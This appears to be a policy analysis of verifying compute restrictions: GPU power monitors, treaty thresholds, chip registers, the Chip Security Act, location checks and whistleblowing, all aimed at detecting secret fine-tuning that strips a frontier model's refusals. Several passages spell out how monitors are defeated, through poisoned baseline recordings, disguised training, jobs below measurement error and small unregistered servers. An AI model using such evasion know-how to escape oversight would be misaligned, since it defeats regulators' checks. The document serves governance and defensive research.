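A cheaper option is to use the GPU's own readings of power, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports about 98 per cent accuracy with this method across nine types of GPU, which suggests that training is recognisable on more than one design. But the operator's software collects the readings and could replace them with old ones. An outside probe controlled by the verifier avoids this problem.

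A program trained on examples of forbidden work may miss a disguise that the examples don't include. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore fitted a statistical model only to permitted work and treated anything else as suspicious.

The experiment used one H200 NVL and 23.4 hours of recordings of electrical current. The GPU ran a language model with 168 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. Reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle counted as permitted work, and training as prohibited. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted the monitor's model to some of the permitted ones, then used separate recordings of permitted work to set the threshold for flagging a window as unusual.

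The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

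The false-alarm figure covers 8.8 hours, but the GPU was answering requests for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms in that half-hour, but it is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would add up to about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 GPUs. A verifier would need a much lower rate or a reliable way to dismiss most alarms automatically.

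### Incomplete and corrupted recordings

The monitor is only as good as its recordings of permitted work. Kimpson tested what happens when they are wrong.

| Recordings of permitted work | Hidden training | Permitted work | Can the verifier tell that something is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Nothing is wrong |
| Only answer-writing recorded | Detected, but usually during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
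| Idle time used to set the threshold, but not to fit the model | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Not from the alarms |
| Training mixed into the recordings | Can be missed | No alarms | Not from the alarms |

The third row shows how an honest mistake can disable the monitor. A model that has never been fitted to idle time scores it as very unusual. If the verifier then raises the threshold enough to stop flagging idle time, the monitor also stops flagging training.

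The last row matters most for a leader who controls the machines, because the verifier has to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later accept training as normal. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and ensure that no training can take place during them. The recordings should also cover several days, because in one test a monitor that relied on a single day's recordings flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

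The verifier can also run some known training to check that the monitor still flags it. The faulty monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training, while the working one flagged all of it. But a monitor that passes this test may still miss disguised training, because corrupted recordings can leave it able to flag only obvious training.

### From one GPU to a whole site

Kimpson's result is the best evidence for outside monitoring, but it comes from the H200, which can attest and so needs such monitoring less. It does not show that the method works on an A100, a gaming card or an Ascend chip. The experiment also did not test one probe shared by several GPUs. A real site may serve many models to many customers, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of permitted work, which would take an unknown amount of effort. The experiment also fixed its disguises in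 advance, whereas a determined operator could adjust them in response to the monitor.

A single meter for the whole site would be simpler. In a large training run, all the GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

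They also tested disguises. The most effective one escaped detection over a full day in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small training experiment it needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. All the site-level power data were simulated, and the researchers chose many of the inference settings themselves, so results at a real data centre could be better or worse.

This method is poorly suited to detecting safeguard removal, however accurate it is. It is designed to detect one dominant training run, which in the simulation accounted for 90 per cent of the peak power of the site's AI work. The normal background included four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, each with 1.25 per cent of peak power. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold with these jobs running, so the alarm is designed not to respond to them.

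### Permitted and forbidden fine-tuning

On a machine that is only allowed to run finished models, any fine-tuning is a violation, and a probe that measures electrical current might catch it within seconds. But fine-tuning is ordinary permitted work on a lab's research cluster, and a forbidden job there can involve the same calculations on different text, so the power measurements for permitted and forbidden jobs would probably be almost identical.

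Kimpson's monitor cannot settle the question either, because an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. When the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. If the operator declared fine-tuning as permitted, the verifier would have to include it in the recordings used to train the monitor, and forbidden fine-tuning would then resemble work the monitor was trained to accept.

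Network taps could in principle do better, since they copy some of the data itself. But a small fine-tuning job may fit in one server. A tap between servers would then miss all the traffic between the chips and could record only what entered and left the server. A random sample of that traffic could easily miss the roughly 40 megabytes of training text.

Re-running is the most promising of these methods for telling the two kinds of fine-tuning apart, because the verifier uses the declared text and the actual weights. For example, suppose a lab declares 1,000 fine-tuning jobs in a month but secretly replaces one of them with a forbidden job. If the verifier picks 50 jobs at random, it has a 5 per cent chance of including the replaced one. If it instead re-runs 1 per cent of every job, it checks them all with only about 1 per cent of the original computing. The replaced job should then fail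 the check, unless the lab has also done the declared training or forged its records convincingly.

The verifier could also inspect the declared text and test whether the finished model still refuses dangerous requests. These checks would make it risky to pass off forbidden training as a declared job. A dishonest leader would then have more reason not to declare the job at all, and the verifier would have to notice that some computing was missing from the declarations.

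### A job smaller than the measurement error

To find undeclared computing, the verifier compares the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared. The comparison is imprecise because AI chips can run at anything from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip monitoring to be most useful where large error bars are acceptable and a small undeclared fraction of computing is not a major concern, but a small fine-tuning job can fall within that fraction.

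For *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimated the size of this error on A100s. Energy sets a limit on hidden work:

hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy / energy per hidden operation

Even the power an A100 draws before it does any calculations is uncertain. The researchers measured between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what the chip had just been doing. With an allowance for meter error, the uncertainty was 41 watts. The least energy-intensive operations they measured used about 0.51 trillionths of a joule each, so 41 watts could power 8 × 10^13 of them per second, or about a quarter of an A100's maximum speed in the usual 16-bit format.

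The energy used by declared work also varies, which adds to the uncertainty. The table shows how much hidden work the verifier could not rule out as it learned more, with each row adding to the information in the row above.

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of the A100's capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy use and the number format of the declared work | Up to 116% |
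| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | Up to 34% |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model calculations the researchers measured | Up to 7.1% |
| That the chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range for its idle power | Up to 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100 per cent because hidden work could use a faster number format than declared work. These are worst-case limits, and the most hidden work the researchers demonstrated in practice was 41 per cent. The limits from the second row down also require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, but Kimpson and colleagues say no method for establishing it is ready to use. If the verifier does not know it, the limit stays at about 100 per cent even after re-running.

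The readings came from the A100's own energy counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory. A meter outside the chip would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, so its error would be larger.

A site with 10,000 A100s has 7.2 million A100-hours of computing in a 30-day month. A safeguard-removal job using 0.1 per cent of that would get 7,200 A100-hours, enough to run 200 A100s for 36 hours.

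| | A100-hours | Share of the site's month |
|---|---|---|
| Light removal of refusals from the trillion-parameter model, high estimate | 110 | 0.0015% |
| The example job | 7,200 | 0.1% |
| An error of 1% | 72,000 | 1% |
| The lowest limit from the A100 study | 425,000 | 5.9% |

The example job would be enough for 65 light removals or one fairly thorough retraining. The lowest limit from the A100 study is 59 times the size of that job. Applying this limit to a whole site gives only a rough guide, because the researchers did not work out how errors combine across many chips. But even a method with an error of 1 per cent could miss ten jobs of this size.

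Separate sensors on each chip could still detect the training job. It uses a tiny share of the site's electricity for the month, but it is the entire load on 200 chips for a day and a half. If those chips were only allowed to run finished models, the change in their current could reveal the job. The verifier might therefore gain more from restricting where training is allowed than from buying better meters.

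For example, a lab could agree to do all its fine-tuning on 500 of the 10,000 GPUs. The verifier would watch the other 9,500 for any training and re-run part of every job run on the 500. This would not solve the problem for a light removal, which would still be only 0.03 per cent of the smaller group's monthly computing. It would also heavily restrict a frontier lab, whose researchers train models on much of its hardware.

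### A100s, gaming cards and Ascend systems

The cost depends mainly on how many devices the verifier needs. The table assumes an illustrative $1,000 per chip to buy, install and inspect a sensor. This excludes staff and the trusted machines for re-running.

| | A100s and A800s | High-end gaming cards | Ascend systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one sensor per chip | $1 billion for 1 million chips | $5 billion for 5 million cards | $1.3 billion for 1.3 million chips |
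| Readiness of sensors | Energy use studied in the laboratory, outside probes still to be tested | Outside probes still to be tested | Outside probes still to be tested |
| Readiness of network taps | Feasible between servers, analysis unsolved | Feasible between machines, but small jobs may stay inside one | Would have to work with Huawei's own links |
| Re-running declared work | Verifier can use its own A100s | Verifier can buy the same cards | Verifier needs Ascend chips or converted code |
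| Access required | Consent of the data centre's owner | Consent of very many private owners | Consent of Chinese companies and probably the government |

Sensors would still be much cheaper than new chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. A verifier could save more by using one sensor per rack, but the measurements would be less precise.

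The A100 is the most practical of the three to monitor. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their energy measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, so measurements from a verifier's own A100s should be a fair guide to the operator's. Fitting the sensors could be awkward, however, because many A100s are mounted together on a board and have no separate supply cables for a probe. Engineers would have to modify the server or settle for one meter per server.

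Gaming cards usually do have such cables, but monitoring them would be realistic only where somebody keeps hundreds in one place.

Ascend systems are technically suitable for power monitoring, but re-running their work is harder for a foreign verifier, which may suspect that Huawei's chips contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware. The two sides could then compare the results, though this would take extra work and the results would match less exactly.

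Access may be the hardest condition to meet for any of these chips. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Because operators would worry that the devices could spy on them or sabotage their machines, Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides inspect, with no internet connection. Inspectors would read the records on site under the operator's supervision. A government might accept this under a treaty, and a regulator could require it of a company. Neither a treaty nor a regulation would put sensors on chips at undeclared sites.

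## Can registers, laws and searches account for the remaining chips?

A power sensor can check only servers that the verifier knows about. To find the rest, researchers and lawmakers have proposed registers in which owners would declare their chips. Inspectors would then search for undeclared chips. A register does not depend on the chip's hardware, so it can list A100s, gaming cards and Ascend systems as easily as B200s.

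### Gathering chips into declared sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft MIRI treaty, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.

The treaty would cover any group of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits per second can pass between their machines, or if they work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

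Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all such groups of chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. It would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so an owner could not explain a missing chip by saying it had failed. But this works only for chips already on the register. If owners had thrown away 50,000 of the roughly 1 million A100s and A800s sold since 2022 and kept no paperwork, inspectors could not tell those chips from hidden ones, and 50,000 hidden chips would be enough for 250 groups of 200.

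Scher and colleagues reject plans to track only new chips, because the number of unmonitored chips matters as well as their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

New chips are much easier to register. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Officials could therefore list each chip before it left the supply chain. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory, so checks on high-bandwidth memory would miss them.

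### Would the treaty cover a fine-tuning job?

The treaty also limits the total computing in a training run.

| Limit | Total computing | Rule for runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run |
| Strict post-training threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Banned if the run alters a model that has already had its main training |
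| Strict threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training includes fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues intend the 10^23 limit for models that exist before the treaty, but their draft's wording also covers later models. They accept that people will keep using open-weight models they have already downloaded, and want only to prevent large modifications.

The estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP holds only at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. A group of that size is just small enough to stay undeclared. The hardware limit is therefore a strong obstacle to training a large new model in secret but a weaker one to altering an old model.

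Removing safeguards takes far less computing than any of these thresholds. The table uses the trillion-parameter example.

| Training text | Computing | Share of the monitored threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 2% |
| 10 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 19% |

A run would need about 52 billion tokens to reach the monitored threshold. Five attempts at the ten-billion-token job, with a third more computing to recalculate results, would come to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That would exceed the threshold if the attempts counted as one run, but the draft does not make clear whether they would. Only a large reinforcement-learning campaign would clearly be illegal. At 40 per cent efficiency, even the low end of the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed would provide about seven times as much computing as the post-training limit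 allows.

The treaty allows training below 10^22 FLOP without oversight or approval, so a lab could remove a model's refusals inside a declared site. Inspectors watching the chips might notice the job, but it would not break the treaty's computing limits.

The limits on hardware are more useful, mainly because they include memory.

| Hardware | Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Memory | Would the owner have to declare it? |
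|---|---|---|---|
| 200 A100s | About 64 | 16,000 gigabytes | Yes |
| 32 A100s | About 10 | 2,560 gigabytes | Yes, because of the memory |
| One server with eight A100s | About 2.5 | 640 gigabytes | No |
| Four RTX 4090 gaming cards | About 1.3 | 96 gigabytes | No |
| One Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | About 300 | 49,000 gigabytes | Yes |

The server with eight A100s is the important gap, because it can hold the trillion-parameter model in compact form. It could do a light removal of the model's refusals in half an hour to 14 hours, plus the time lost converting the weights.

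Other proposed treaties would cover even less. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* starts regulating hardware at 10^17 FLOP per second and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^18, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Neither threshold would cover a group of 200 A100s. But *A Narrow Path* would also require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however little computing they take. A similar rule for changes that remove refusals would suit this problem better than any limit on FLOP, although inspectors would still have to detect the change.

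### Sites that nobody declared

If an owner leaves a site off the register, inspectors have to find it some other way. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how finding sites gets harder as they get smaller. They looked mainly at cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite picture.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How easily can outsiders recognise it? |
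|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, because so small a building rarely has them |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive exterior, and the site fits in a 12-metre container |

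A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on a building this small would stand out.

The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In the test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. But their size estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If operators deliberately conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They leave consumer GPUs out of the analysis.

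Two hundred A100s belong near the bottom of the table. At 400 watts each, the chips would draw 80 kilowatts, and the whole site perhaps 150. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 100 kilowatts, and millions of other commercial customers use about that much power. If a program screened the electricity records of a million such customers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent buildings to search. They also could not tell from the outside whether an ordinary data centre held 200 unlisted chips.

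### What the Chip Security Act would cover

No country has a register like the one in MIRI's treaty. The nearest thing in American law is export controls, which since 2022 have restricted where companies may sell advanced AI chips. But restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

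Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to try to stop this. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and Rehman (2026) quotes it at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip had been diverted to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the department's options as inspections, formal statements from companies, and signals from the chips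 showing their location. The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports to the export-control agency whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted.

The table applies this version to five cases.

| Chips | Would the Act cover them? |
|---|---|
| H100s shipped from the United States to Malaysia after the rule takes effect | Yes |
| A100s that a company in Malaysia then transfers to another company there | Probably, because A100s are under export controls |
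| A100s that are already abroad and never move again | Apparently not |
| Any chips in an American lab's data centre in the United States | No |
| Ascend chips that Huawei sells within China | No |

The fourth row matters most here because an American lab's leader could remove a model's safeguards on chips that have never left the country, and the Act would not apply to those chips.

The Act could still produce part of a register, because it would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The think tank CNAS (2025) had similarly suggested that companies notify the government when they export, re-export or change the ownership of a controlled chip.

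As of 5 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but not yet law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that members of Congress had moved in July to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders needed no other approval after his, but they had not released the bill's text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. If it becomes law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, companies may not have to comply until December 2027.

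### How a chip can show where it is

The best-known option in the Act is a location check based on delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the landmark. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is but not nearer, so an honest owner with a poor connection might fail the check. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite positioning signals are easy to fake, so they would not work as well.

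The location check is only as reliable as the chip's proof of identity, which requires a secret key in the chip. Most location checks would therefore have the same gaps as attestation. An A100's response could not be trusted without a usable key, so an inspector would have to check the chip in person. This makes the Act's inspection option more important for old chips than for new ones.

Cost estimates have become less optimistic. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at under $1 million. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown research group CSET, called the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The two estimates are not directly comparable, because CSET recommends combining the signals with physical inspections.

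CSET compared several methods, including inspections by video and by post, and judged a combination of signals and physical inspections the most practical. It expects such a system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks others have neglected. It recommends that companies try different methods before the government settles on one, and that an independent body run the landmarks. That would avoid the conflict of interest in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, where the chip vendor checks its own customers.

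### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said NVIDIA representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reported that the representatives never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it. Two weeks later, NVIDIA announced that foreign GPU rental companies must run its location software, which makes Foster's account more believable.

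NVIDIA has also argued against putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the law explicitly forbids these. But the sentence it quotes only bars anyone from reading the law as requiring features that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. Companies could still add such features voluntarily.

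That sentence reassures buyers, but it also means that the government could not use the Act to require chips that refuse unapproved work.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the more practical complaint that tracking doesn't fit how companies build, install and move chips. Some data centres, for example, have no outside connection over which a chip could answer a signal. Supporters reply that the Act is flexible enough to allow periodic inspections of these sites instead. This is a fair answer, but it gives up the main advantage of signals, their low cost per chip.

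The inspections may also be too predictable. Rehman notes that they need only be "periodic", whereas surprise visits would give an owner less time to move anything incriminating.

### The right place and the wrong job

Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, not how it is being used. It could detect chips smuggled into the wrong country, but two hundred A100s in a lab's own data centre in Virginia would pass every location check while being used to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

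A register is still worth having because other checks depend on it. Once the verifier knows about those 200 chips, it can put sensors on them, ask the lab to report how they are used, or require the lab to switch them off. Switching off may be the best choice for A100s, because they provide very little of a frontier lab's computing power and a disconnected server is much easier to check than a busy one.

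If a register missed 1,000 A100s, the danger would depend on who had them. A thousand chips scattered among failed start-ups and university storerooms would pose a small risk, but 200 held by someone who also has a frontier model's weights would pose a serious one. Regulators could therefore start with an inventory of every chip that frontier labs, their parent companies and their cloud providers own or rent.

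### Should the rules go lower?

The obvious response to these gaps is to lower the limits until they cover single servers and gaming cards.

The limits may have to fall anyway. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to 0.6, or about two high-end gaming cards, after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case, so they also want to restrict research on better training methods.

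A compute limit low enough to cover the small training runs that can remove a model's refusals would also cover a lot of harmless work. At 40 per cent efficiency, one H100 could do the arithmetic for the ten-million-token job in about 80 minutes, and a high-end gaming card could do it in about four hours. Students and small companies routinely do more training than that, and a regulator could not read a report on every run.

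Intrusion is a bigger obstacle to registering gaming cards than money. If there were 5 million high-end cards and inspectors checked 1 per cent of them each year at $500 a visit, the visits would cost $25 million. But inspectors would have to make 50,000 visits a year, many of them to people's homes. Few democracies would accept that much intrusion when any particular hidden card would still have a 99 per cent chance of escaping a visit that year.

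Such a register could also help an abusive government. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could misuse powers to control AI hardware centrally, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest limiting the authorities' powers to narrow purposes, making the system transparent and sharing control of it among several countries.

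Those safeguards matter even more when the government might want a model that doesn't refuse requests. Moving chips into a few declared sites would make them easier to inspect, but also easier for a head of government to seize. A register of private computers would show that leader who else could run a powerful model. If the national government alone kept the register, its leader could leave the government's own chips off it.

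A better compromise would be to register large purchases. About 48 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 16 H100s, and at an illustrative $2,000 each they would cost nearly $100,000. Sellers could report orders of that size without recording people who buy one or two cards for games. The treaty draft already asks countries to make reasonable efforts to notice when people collect chips in this way. Sellers' reports would miss many second-hand cards and any order below the reporting threshold.

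### People who might tell

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with less than 8 H100-equivalents, such as a server with eight A100s. The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research. Many of them depend on people instead of chips and could also reveal secret fine-tuning.

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects, and suggests anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants, or be stationed full-time inside AI labs, as they have been at American nuclear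 power plants since 1978.

These methods are strong against a big project and weak against a small one. If each person who knows about the work has the same independent chance of reporting it, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is each person's chance of reporting and *n* is the number of people who know. The last row uses the 287 named contributors to GPT-4.

| People who know | 1% chance each | 5% chance each | 20% chance each |
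|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 287 | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are probably too high for a small group, because a leader who needs only three people can choose the three most loyal. Rewards and legal protection would help by raising each person's chance of reporting. If that chance rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the three reports would rise from about 3 to about 49 per cent.

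The number of people needed may also fall. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A leader who could have an AI agent do the fine-tuning might need only someone to provide the chips and weights.

One of Scher's proposals is for five or more people from different parts of a company to sign regular declarations that no forbidden work is under way. Employees who knew nothing about a secret job would sign in good faith. A search of offices and computers could find records of the job, but a judge would first need a reason to order it. Judges and police may also be unwilling to investigate their own head of government. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

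A leader's order to keep quiet is easier to resist if the law already requires people to report. In 1973 the director of the CIA told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter, and Scher proposes that leaders make similar declarations about secret AI projects. A legislature could impose the same duty on AI labs in advance, so that the duty would not depend on the leader giving the orders.

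A register would make that duty much easier to carry out. Without one, a technician who sees a rack of old A100s has no reason to suspect a violation, and would have to know which AI model the chips were running to report one. If every A100 server in a lab had to carry a registered number, the technician would only have to notice that a number was missing. Electricians, cleaners and repair staff could then also be witnesses, even though the leader had told none of them about the job.
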